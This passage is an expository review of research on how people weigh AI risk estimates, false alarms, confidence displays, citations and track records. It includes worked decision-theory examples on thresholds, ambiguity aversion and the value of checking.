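Many systems give an alarm without a probability, so users have to judge how much it means. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this with 377 people who estimated the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21. They then saw an AI's answer, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's answer. They moved furthest when it contradicted something they had been almost sure of, whether or not they knew the AI's error rates.

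Bayes' rule generally implies a smaller change in a risk estimate when someone is already almost certain. An alarm that multiplies the odds by 4 should raise a 30% risk to 63%, but a 1% risk only to 4%. A team that is rightly almost certain a site is safe may give an alarm too much weight. If it then pays for protection and finds no threat, it may give the next alarm too little weight.

Developers need to allow for such reactions when they choose how easily a system raises alarms. For example, the earlier team with a threshold of 10% might have 1,000 sites, 200 of which contain the hazard. At a sensitive setting, the system raises alarms at 600 sites and catches 190 hazards, while at a strict setting it raises alarms at 250 sites and catches 150. If the team protects itself at every alarm, and only then, it loses 3,500 units with the sensitive setting and 3,750 with the strict one.

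But 68% of the alarms at the sensitive setting are false. If this leads the team to ignore one alarm in ten at random, its loss rises to 4,150 units. Ignoring 4% is enough to remove the sensitive setting's advantage, provided the team would follow every alarm at the strict setting.

American tornado warnings provide a large natural test of how people react to false alarms, since about 75% of the warnings are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 onwards in areas with different shares of false alarms. They found that tornadoes killed and injured significantly more people where a larger share of recent local warnings had been false, as The Christian Science Monitor reports in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

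*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) analysed four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States about tornado warnings. People's beliefs about the share of false alarms were unrelated to the actual share in their county. Neither the actual share nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Those who believed that more warnings were false were more likely to report taking action.

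Each study has an obvious weakness. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties, and people may not accurately report what they do in a tornado. The surveys still weaken the simple "cry wolf" explanation, because people can hardly react to a local false-alarm rate they don't know. Taking shelter is also a small burden compared with being caught in a tornado, so false alarms may do more harm where protection is more burdensome. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that people become less likely to act early on hazards with many false alarms, and that openness from the agencies that issue warnings can reduce scepticism.

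A miss that causes harm can make people more cautious, at least for a while. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of young drivers who made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months after a severe collision. Risky driving increased again in the third month, though it stayed below its earlier level. If a team is injured at a site with a stated risk of 1%, it may distrust every low estimate for some time and then slowly relax, and neither change would necessarily reflect how accurate the system is.

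### Effects on people's own confidence

Working with an AI can also change how sure people are of their own judgements. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people the income-guessing task that Ma and colleagues also used. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average stated confidence was also 80%. Without help, participants were right 64% of the time.

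People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and some of this shift remained after the AI was gone. Their accuracy did not change, so calibration got worse for most of them. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards it took them further from their true accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy also fell, from a weak 0.17 in the first stage to 0.03 in the last, so confidence no longer indicated who was good at the task.

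When people learned after each question whether they had been right, their confidence moved less towards the AI's. In the last stage, it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. But nobody went through all three stages without an AI, so practice may account for part of the change.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes a better controlled, preregistered test in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in photographs were cancerous. They first judged 100 images and learned the correct answer after each, then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test with no AI and no feedback.

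Three groups of 100 people saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time. The first group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, and the third saw only the labels "blast" (cancerous) or "non-blast".

Only the original, underconfident probabilities improved people's calibration. In the group shown these probabilities, the reliability term of the Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. It hardly changed in the other two groups. The novices in the first group were still overconfident at the test, but less than at the start. According to the fitted calibration curve, cells to which they gave a 90% probability of cancer were cancerous roughly two thirds of the time at the start and about three quarters of the time at the test.

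Participants seem to have copied the AI's general level of certainty. They did not learn which cells were hard to classify. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points in every group, and an exploratory analysis found no extra gain in how informative people's judgements were if they had seen probabilities. A calibrated AI that is 94% accurate has to give most of its estimates close to 0 or 100%. Novices who are right about 70% of the time should be much less certain, so the underconfident display happened to suit them better.

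The experiment took place in a single session, so it cannot show whether the improvement lasts. It also had no group that was told to give less extreme answers, an instruction that might have worked as well and would not have required an AI. A display that alters an estimate to teach people to be less certain can also mislead them about the case in front of them. The paper acknowledges this conflict and recommends keeping the accurate probability available and clearly labelling any altered number as a teaching aid.

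## How cited sources and track records affect reliance

When outcomes are rare, a team has to judge an estimate largely by its source. The team may know how often the system has been right before, what data its developer used or which documents the system cites. How much should that information affect how far the team relies on the estimate?

### How much a doubtful source should count

The earlier calculation for a system that might be worthless follows a general formula. If r is the probability that the estimate is informative, the risk to act on is

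risk = r × estimate + (1 − r) × base rate.

Suppose the estimate is 2%, the base rate is still 20% and the threshold is still 10%. If r is 0.9, the risk to act on is 3.8%, and the team should go in unprotected. If r is 0.5, the risk is 11%, and the team should use protection. The decision changes at r = (20 − 10)/(20 − 2), or about 0.56.

For this team, doubt about the source matters only when the estimate is reassuring. If the estimate is 40%, the team should use protection whatever r is, because the risk is 20% even if the source is worthless. With a base rate of 4%, the team would normally go in unprotected, so doubt matters only when the estimate is alarming. If the estimate is 30%, for example, the team should use protection only if r is above 0.23.

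The formula assumes that a bad source is merely uninformative, but a bad source can also mislead. If the developer's records left out flooded basements, the system might estimate the risk at 2% for sites where it is actually 35%. If there were a 50% chance that the records had this gap, the risk to act on would be 18.5%, not 11%.

The team also has to set r after seeing the estimate, because the estimate can be evidence about the source. Suppose a sound system would state 2% at half of all sites, while a broken one would state 2% everywhere. If a team first thought the two equally likely and then saw an estimate of 2%, it should give the system a one in three chance of being sound, which makes the risk 14%.

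"Half reliable" can also mean that the system is always informative but its estimates are too extreme, which recalibration can correct. Moving halfway from 2% to the base rate on the log-odds scale gives 6.7%, which is below the threshold, whereas a 50% chance that the source is worthless gives 11%.

References should affect the decision by changing r, the probability that the system is sound. Suppose a team starts with r = 0.8 and believes that a worthless system is five times as likely as a sound one to cite a page that doesn't exist. If the team finds such a citation, it should lower r to 0.44 and raise the risk it acts on from 5.6% to 12%.

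### Trust in answers with references

People do not seem to react to bad references this way. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as inflation, gun control and vaccines. Each answer had the same wording for everyone, but some people also saw links to references, or coloured marks for well-supported and doubtful statements. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

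References raised the trust score by 0.09 points. To find out whether their quality mattered, Li and Aral replaced one reference in some answers with a broken link or an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was only 0.02 points lower, which was not statistically significant. Most people probably didn't notice the bad reference. There was no sign that they did even in the first answer, which they spent the most time reading. But Li and Aral changed only one reference per answer, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every reference were bad.

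In Li and Aral's experiment, green marks showed that a statement had supporting evidence online, and orange marks showed that the evidence conflicted or that there was none. The marks lowered trust by 0.16 points, and trust was a further 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange marks than when they saw both colours. Li and Aral conclude that such marks reduce trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but nobody in the experiment saw only green marks. The lower trust may also have been justified, since the orange claims were ones that other pages contradicted or didn't support.

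Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw no citations, one per answer or five per answer. Some were shown citations to the top search results for the answer, while others were shown random pages that the system had found for other participants' questions.

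Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their estimates imply an increase of only 0.13 points, and they report no direct test of whether it differs from zero. They also analysed the ten ratings from each person as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. The study provides stronger evidence that relevant citations raise trust than that random ones do.

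A 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues seems to point the other way. People answered factual questions with the help of a language model, and they relied less on its wrong answers when it listed sources. Kim and colleagues measured what people did, whereas the studies by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues measured what people said about an answer. Many of Li and Aral's questions were policy debates without a simple right answer, and nobody lost anything by trusting too much.

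The sources differed too. Kim and colleagues had checked that theirs contained high-quality, correct information, so anyone who read one could discover that the AI was wrong. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note that participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggest that the sources' credibility may explain more of the benefit than their contents. This is possible, but a respectable name beside a wrong answer would probably increase reliance on it, and reliance fell.

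A review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, offers a simpler reason, which is that sources make an answer easier to check. Explanations can make the answer feel complete without making it easier to check, and in the experiments they reviewed, explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

References can raise trust in an AI's answers and still lead people to follow fewer wrong ones, if enough people check them. Suppose people follow 70% of wrong answers when there are no references. With references, those who check reject every wrong answer, but the others are reassured and follow 80%. If a quarter of people check, the overall share of wrong answers followed falls from 70% to 60%. If only a tenth check, it rises from 70% to 72%.

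### How often people check

Most people say they check AI answers at least sometimes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI systems at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online and looking at the sources the chatbot gave.

Studies that record behaviour find much less checking. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to question nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judge the accuracy of their answers. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to compare the systems reliably, but the low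 rates are notable because the students had been asked to judge accuracy.

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked citations on 193 of 1,976 answers. A check meant only hovering over a citation to see the web address, so this figure may overstate how often people read a source. People who saw five citations per answer were more likely to check at least once than those who saw one (59 of 101, compared with 24 of 96).

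People who checked the citations also reported less trust in the answer. Looking at a citation may lower trust, or people may look because they already doubt the answer. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation because they regard checking as a sign of distrust. People who looked at a random citation did not trust later answers any less, which is hard to explain if they had recognised the citation as irrelevant.

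Checking was far more common in the fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues. They gave 208 people eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two evidence documents on the same page. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

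| Study | What counted as a check | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | Clicking on at least one source | 22–28% of the time |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking on a reference in ChatGPT, the system with the most checking | About 12% |
| Warren, Shklovski and colleagues | Opening both documents for every claim | 64% of people |

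The rates are not directly comparable because the studies counted different things. The last rate is probably high because people could see the evidence with one click, without going to another website, and because their whole task was to judge the AI. A team that wants its members to read the basis of a risk estimate could make it similarly easy to reach by putting the relevant passage next to the number. It is harder to reproduce the focus on judging the AI in ordinary work, where people usually want to get on with something else.

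People also checked less when the AI explained its verdict. Without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw an explanation. Overall, people used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and these rates did not differ significantly with the explanation. Because everyone could open the documents, the experiment cannot show how much having evidence improved decisions.

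### What people check against

Checking an AI's answers helps only if people use material that can expose an error. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with answers an AI had extracted from three science articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against an explanation written by a language model.

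People judged the answers faster with the three paragraphs or the AI explanation than with the full article. Those with the three paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, although the full article may be better for complicated questions. Those with the AI explanation accepted more answers and missed more of the errors.

The comparison put the explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect. A model told to look for mistakes might have done better. Still, the risk exists in any product that uses one AI to defend the output of another. For a risk estimate, the equivalent would be giving the team a paragraph on why 2% is reasonable when it needs the inspection record.

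The documents in the experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues did not name their sources. The researchers told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, but some still found them hard to trust fully. These participants looked for clues to reliability in the format and language, and most often in the statistics. One participant wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", though they could not have known whether the sources were respectable.

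Warren, Shklovski and colleagues infer from written comments that figures alone made some documents seem credible. This is plausible but unmeasured, because nobody compared the same document with and without figures. If it is right, people may give a stated risk of 2.3% more weight than "low risk" even when nothing supports either.

### Whether the references support the answer

The quality of references matters a great deal because so few people check them. Two of the nine Google answers that Li and Aral collected in January 2024 had faulty references before the researchers altered anything. One, a medical answer, said that a tetanus and diphtheria booster every ten years was "recommended for age 19-26", while the article it cited recommended boosters for a much wider range of ages. A 40-year-old who relied on the answer could have wrongly concluded that they didn't need one.

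The other answer was about how governments fight inflation. It included tax cuts and higher public spending, which are measures against deflation, and it cited an article on how governments fight deflation. A reader who checked these two measures against the article might well have found that they matched, and had to ask whether the article was about the right subject to notice the problem. The same can happen with a risk estimate if the AI cites a sound survey of a different kind of building.

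Nine answers are too few to show how common such errors are. Ouyang and Narechania examined 1,517 references in 270 answers from the nine systems in July 2025. They rated how up to date, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective each reference was, giving 1 to 4 points for each quality. ChatGPT and Claude had the highest average total, 15.5 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest, 11.7. The scores are partly subjective, since one researcher assigned them and then agreed the final values with a second. They also apply only to the sources themselves, so a high score doesn't prove that a source supports the sentence that cites it.

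A source's apparent authority was a poor guide to its relevance or accuracy. The references from Qwen, a Chinese system, had the second-highest average score for authority (3.2) but the lowest for relevance (2.0) and accuracy (2.3). This may be partly because a page that didn't exist got the minimum score for relevance and accuracy, but could still score highly for authority if it seemed to come from a respected publisher. A reader who saw the publisher's name but didn't click the link would also think the source was authoritative.

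The number of references is also a poor guide to how much evidence supports an answer. Claude gave exactly ten in every repeated test, which Ouyang and Narechania attribute to a fixed setting. All these systems have since changed, and newer ones may cite better or worse.

### What "90% accurate" means for one case

Users often learn how good a system is from a single accuracy figure. Suppose a system that answers "hazard" or "no hazard" is 90% accurate, and 20% of sites contain the hazard. Out of 1,000 sites, it gets 100 wrong. The risk at a particular site depends on how many of these errors are missed hazards and how many are false alarms.

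| The 100 errors | Risk after "no hazard" | Risk after "hazard" |
|---|---|---|
| All are missed hazards | 11% | 100% |
| The error rate is the same at hazardous and harmless sites | 3% | 69% |
| All are false alarms | 0% | 67% |

Someone who takes "90% accurate" to mean a 10% chance of error in every case would put the risk after a "no hazard" answer at 10%, exactly the team's threshold. The true risk could be higher or lower. Accuracy also looks better when hazards are rare. If only 10% of sites contained the hazard, a system that always answered "no hazard" would be 90% accurate.

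An overall accuracy figure can still help, as it did in the hotel-review experiment described earlier. But participants in that experiment chose between two answers with equal stakes, so the kind of error mattered less than it does to someone deciding about a hazard.

People also disagree about what a percentage on a single answer means. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confident". Some took the figure to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed high confidence meant the AI had already checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

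These readings lead to different decisions. If "no hazard, 85% confident" means a 15% chance that the hazard is present, a team with a threshold of 10% should use protection. If it means that 85% of the report matches its source, the figure doesn't estimate the chance of a hazard. A team that takes it to mean "already checked" may go in unprotected. A sample of eight people is too small to show how common each reading is, but individuals shifted between them, which suggests that the label needs to state exactly what the number refers to.

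The same researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, source icons or both. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. In the version with percentages, the two levels were 85% and 30%, which is a large difference if taken literally. No display differed significantly from the others in rated accuracy.

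People were also poor at spotting the errors. They rated correct answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, although one wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

### What a track record can add

Learning whether a single answer was right affected trust far more than any of these displays did. After Warren, Eser and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, the displays no longer affected trust. Among people who had seen a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

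It makes sense for an error to count for more than a correct answer. Suppose someone is unsure whether a chatbot is right 90% or 60% of the time. A correct answer is 1.5 times as likely if the rate is 90%, while a wrong answer is 4 times as likely if it is 60%. Still, one answer is a small sample, and even a chatbot that is right 90% of the time gets one answer in ten wrong on average.

People also respond to a track record they cannot verify. Li and Aral told one group what share of users had found AI answers on each topic helpful, but the figures were random. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. People had no way of knowing the figures were random, so their reaction was reasonable, but a misleading rating can therefore change trust more than adding references did. Helpfulness ratings also don't measure accuracy, since a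 user may find a risk estimate helpful because they can use it to justify going ahead.

General information about how a system works seems to have little effect. Li and Aral showed another group a description adapted from Google's own. It said Google had trained the system specifically for search, using high-quality web results to support its answers, and listed weaknesses such as bias and misreading of sources. Average trust did not change, although it rose among people who had never used generative AI. This is a reasonable response, because the description included both strengths and weaknesses and gave no information about the specific answer people were judging.

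Details of the training data are more useful when they help to separate good estimates from bad ones. For example, knowing that none of a developer's inspections covered flooded basements lowers r at sites with flooded basements and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The total number of inspections, such as "10,000 inspections", does not indicate whether r should be high at a particular site.

In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements. By contrast, when Cabrera and colleagues described the kinds of cases in which an AI tended to fail, people detected more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in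 three tasks. Blanchard and colleagues think that such targeted information is promising but that the evidence for it is limited.

The most useful track record for a risk estimate shows what happened in similar cases with the same stated risk. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is worthless, in which case the base rate of 20% applies. If the system states a 2% risk, the risk to act on is 11%. The team then learns that the system stated 2% at ten similar sites and none contained the hazard. This would happen 82% of the time if the system were sound, but only 11% of the time if it were worthless. The probability that the system is sound, r, therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88, the risk to act on falls to about 4%, and the team can go in unprotected.

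Ten sites are enough here only because the team is deciding whether the risk is 2% or 20%. If the true risk at such sites were 12%, still above the threshold, the team would have a 28% chance of seeing the same clean record.

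## How people treat uncertain and unverified estimates

A team often has no record from similar sites and has to act on an unverified estimate. If the estimate comes with a caveat, such as "about 5%, low confidence", it isn't obvious whether the team should act differently than it would on a plain "5%". Economists have argued about a version of this question since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg published a puzzle about urns.

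### Ellsberg's urns

One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A person chooses which urn to draw from and wins a prize for drawing the right colour. Many people prefer the urn with known proportions whether the winning colour is red or black.

No single set of probabilities justifies both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when red wins must think the unknown urn gives less than a 50% chance of red. If they also prefer the known urn when black wins, they must think the unknown urn gives less than a 50% chance of black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion.

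Not everyone has it. Schmidt and Biessmann, in *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, let people choose between a sure 25 cents and a lottery, and in half the rounds they hid part of the odds. They assumed that people treat a chance of winning p as

p − βA/2,

where A is the share of the odds that is hidden and β is the person's ambiguity aversion. If p is 50%, half the odds are hidden and β is 0.4, the person acts as if the chance were 40%. About 42% of participants were averse to both risk and ambiguity, but 32% were tolerant of both.

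### When low confidence should change a decision

If "low confidence" means that the source may be worthless, the team should move its estimate towards the base rate. If the team has already done this and arrived at 5%, the remaining doubt is about whether the true risk is higher or lower than 5%.

This doubt doesn't matter for a single visit if the team wants the lowest average loss, as with the earlier site whose risk was either 2% or 38%. Average loss is proportional to the probability, so a risk equally likely to be 1% or 9% gives the same average loss as a known 5%.

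Most decision theorists regard ambiguity aversion as a mistake, according to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018). In a well-known argument for this view, the statistician Howard Raiffa argued that a person facing the unknown urn can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. Whatever the urn contains, they then have a 50% chance of winning, so they should not pay extra for the known urn.

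That argument works less well for hazards. A mixture of balls that is bad for a bet on red is good for a bet on black, but a site team cannot bet on the hazard being present. A defender of ambiguity aversion can also object that the 5% average depends on weights nobody has measured. If the team has no evidence that 1% and 9% are equally likely, or that 15% is impossible, it may prefer to act on the highest risk it cannot rule out. It would then pay 5 for protection so that it cannot face the average loss of 7.5 that a 15% risk would bring.

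This cautious rule ignores how plausible the worst case is. Someone can nearly always imagine a risk above 10%, so a team that followed the rule strictly would protect itself in almost every case and gain little from an AI estimate.

Doubt about the risk matters more when the team relies on the same system many times. Suppose it makes 100 unprotected visits. If the risk is known to be 5% on each visit, the average total loss is 250 units and the chance of losing 500 or more is about 3%. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% on every visit or 9% on every visit, the average is still 250, but the chance of losing 500 or more is about 21%, because one fault in the system affects all the visits and the errors don't cancel out. A team that could not survive a loss of 500 has good reason to care about this doubt, even if it has no particular dislike of ambiguity.

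Friedman and Zeckhauser add an ethical reason. Many people think it is wrong to harm someone without concrete evidence. For example, a court should not convict a defendant merely because most people like the defendant are guilty. This reason matters when a decision burdens other people, but much less when a team is deciding how to protect itself.

### What a check is worth

The clearest reason to treat a doubtful 5% differently is that the team may be able to find out more. Suppose the unknown urn holds 100 balls and is equally likely to contain 90 red and 10 black or 10 red and 90 black. Someone who bets on a colour without drawing first has a 50% chance of winning. If they first draw a ball, put it back and bet on its colour, their chance rises to 82%. A practice draw from the known urn would not help. *The price for instrumentally valuable information* (Bricet, 2018) proposes an experiment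 with practice draws to measure how much people value information when the odds are known and when they aren't.

The same calculation applies to a site. In the earlier example of a stated 2% risk, a base rate of 20% and an even chance that the estimate is sound, the risk to act on is 11%. Without more information, the best choice is therefore protection, at a cost of 5.

Now suppose the team can find out whether the estimate is sound, perhaps by asking the developer whether its records cover this kind of building. If the estimate is sound, the team goes in unprotected and loses 1 unit on average. If it isn't, the team uses protection and loses 5 units. The average loss with the check is 3 units, so the check is worth up to 2 units.

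If the estimate is 90% likely to be sound, the team would still go in unprotected without checking it, and would lose 1.9 on average. A check would reduce the average loss to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it is worth only 0.5.

| Chance that the estimate is sound | Best choice without a check | Average cost without a check | Average cost with a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Protect | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
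| 50% | Protect | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 56% | Either | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 70% | Go in unprotected | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 90% | Go in unprotected | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The check is most useful when the team is closest to changing its decision, and has no value if no result could change it. If the system had stated 40%, for example, the team should protect itself whether or not the estimate was sound. The low rates at which people check AI answers therefore don't always indicate carelessness.

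Checking a system is worth more if the team will use it again. Suppose a check costs 20 units and its result applies to every site rated at 2%. If there is an even chance that the estimates are sound, the check isn't worth its cost for one visit but is worth it over ten.

Inspecting the site is different from checking the source. With a perfect inspection, the team would pay for protection only at the 11% of sites that need it. The average cost would be 0.55, which makes the inspection worth 4.45. If the 11% were a known probability, the inspection would still be worth 4.45, but checking the source would be worth nothing.

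### What people pay for warnings

In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) tested how well people judge the value of a warning. They gave 207 people, mostly students, $25 each. Participants lost $20 if they drew a black ball, unless they had paid $5 for protection, so protection was worthwhile when the risk was above 25%. They could also bid up to $5 for a warning. They knew the chance of a black ball, how often the warning gave false alarms and how often it missed a black ball.

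To someone who cares only about average cost, the warning is worth

cost without a warning − (chance of an alarm × $5 + chance of a missed black ball × $20),

or nothing if this is negative. The cost without a warning is that of the better fixed policy, always protecting or never protecting. For three of the warnings, the formula gives these values.

| Chance of a black ball | Warning with no errors | False alarms for half of white balls | Misses half of black balls |
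|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0 | $0.75 |
| 20% | $3.00 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| 30% | $3.50 | $1.75 | $1.25 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $1.25 | $0 |

False alarms reduce the value most when black balls are rare, because many white balls can then trigger them, while misses reduce it most when black balls are common.

The average bid was close to the correct value, but individual bids varied widely. Only 22% were within 50 cents of the correct value, while a quarter were at least $1 too high and another quarter at least 83 cents too low. Bids fell as the warnings got worse, but not by enough, so people tended to pay too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones.

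The evidence for overpayment is stronger. When the chance of a black ball was 10% or 20%, people bid an average of 61 cents too much for warnings whose only errors were false alarms. They bid 26 cents too little for warnings with no errors, but this was not statistically significant.

Many participants seem to have treated false alarms and misses as the same thing. In a separate task, some received an all-clear from a warning that could give false alarms but never missed a black ball, so the ball had to be white. Even so, 28% paid for protection, compared with 5% when the warning made no errors. When asked to explain their protection choices, 70 of 206 people mentioned whether any sources were dishonest or how many were. Attitudes to risk and mistakes in calculating probabilities explained only part of the pattern.

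A team could make the same mistake with an AI system that often raises false alarms but rarely misses a hazard. It might distrust the system's all-clears, which are the most reliable part of its output. Ugarov and colleagues recommend better ways to present false alarms and missed hazards. They note that doctors interpret medical tests better when they see expected numbers of cases instead of conditional probabilities. They also warn that people who buy an oversensitive alarm may later ignore it.

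### Chance and lack of knowledge

An estimate can be uncertain because the event depends on chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the AI lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). If a hazard is present at half of the sites that look identical to the AI, more records of the same kind won't improve its estimates. But if its records include no flooded basements, inspecting some would improve them.

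How far people rely on an AI's estimate should depend on whether its uncertainty comes from chance or from a gap in the AI's knowledge. Chance limits people's own judgement as much as the AI's, so it gives them no reason to prefer their own. A gap in the AI's knowledge, for example about flooded basements, can be a good reason to do so, at least for someone who knows about the subject.

In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 80 people each. Participants estimated the price of a house from four facts, such as its living space, then saw a price range from a simulated AI and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured what fraction of the distance to the middle of the range people moved. Someone who went from $200,000 to $250,000 when the middle was $300,000 would score 0.5.

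In one experiment, half the participants learned that the range around an AI's estimate reflected variation in the data, and the other half that it reflected limits to the AI's knowledge. Everyone had passed a test on what their explanation meant. People relied on the AI less when the range was wider. When the range was attributed to variation in the data and a person's first estimate lay outside it, the fitted reliance score fell from 0.84 for a range of 10% either side of the middle to 0.57 for a range of 90%. Reliance seemed to fall faster when the range was attributed to limits to the AI's knowledge, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). With 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

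Treating the two labels alike was also reasonable in this experiment. Whichever label a range had, the researchers had set it so that the true price lay three quarters of the way from the middle to one end, so wider ranges came with worse estimates in both groups.

In the other experiment, one group saw only the range, and another also saw separate ratings, from "very low" to "very high", of the uncertainty due to chance and to lack of knowledge. Average reliance was almost the same in the two groups, at 0.48 and 0.45. Among people who saw the ratings, reliance fell from 0.88 when both were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. At least half of the responses ignored the AI entirely when both ratings were very high. Again, the two sources of uncertainty had similar effects.

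In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Uncertainty from randomness in the data and uncertainty from limits to the AI's knowledge both reduced their reliance on the AI, but randomness reduced it more. The opposite seems more reasonable, since randomness should make people's own predictions less accurate too. Perhaps some participants took "randomness in the data" to mean that the data were bad.

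The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that popular definitions of aleatoric uncertainty (from chance) and epistemic uncertainty (from missing knowledge) directly contradict each other. For example, a gas leak may look like chance to a system without a gas sensor, but a developer could reduce that uncertainty by adding one. A team using the estimate mainly needs to know whether more information could change it and what that information would cost.

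### Ranges and prediction sets

A range for the risk itself can help the team decide whether to seek more information. The value of that information depends on where the range lies relative to the decision threshold, here 10%. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 6%, finding out which is worth nothing, because the team should go in unprotected either way. If it is equally likely to be 8% or 12%, finding out is worth 0.5 units, even though the range is narrower. For 2% or 20%, it is worth 2 units.

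A wide range can also make people too comfortable with their own guess. In both house-price experiments, people moved much less towards the AI's estimate if their first guess was inside its range. A wider range contains more guesses, so people may mistake the AI's uncertainty for agreement. A team that expects a 4% risk and sees "1% to 21%" might keep to 4%, although the middle of the range is 11%.

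When the answer is one of several categories, such as possible diagnoses, a system can display a prediction set, which is a list of answers that should include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The developer uses past cases to find a probability cut-off that achieves this. The system lists every answer above the cut-off, and a longer list indicates more doubt.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it has the same weakness as an overall accuracy figure. If 8% of sites contain the hazard, a system that always lists only "no hazard" is right at 92% of sites and meets the guarantee, but it misses every hazard. To prevent this, the developer would have to require that the lists also include the right answer at 90% of the hazardous sites.

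Evidence on whether showing people uncertainty improves their decisions is mixed. Holstein and colleagues cite Marusich and colleagues, who found that it did in three experiments, and Zhang and colleagues, who found that confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but did not significantly improve their performance. They also cite a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighting the parts of AI-written code that were likely to contain errors made programmers more efficient, but highlighting the parts the AI had been least sure about when writing did not.

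### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

American intelligence analysts state how likely something is and, separately, how much confidence they have in that judgement. Their guidelines base the level of confidence on such things as the number and quality of sources and the gaps in what analysts know. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a single level combines three different things:

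- how far the judgement depends on evidence about the case instead of prior assumptions
- how widely reasonable people could disagree about the probability
- how much further information could change it.

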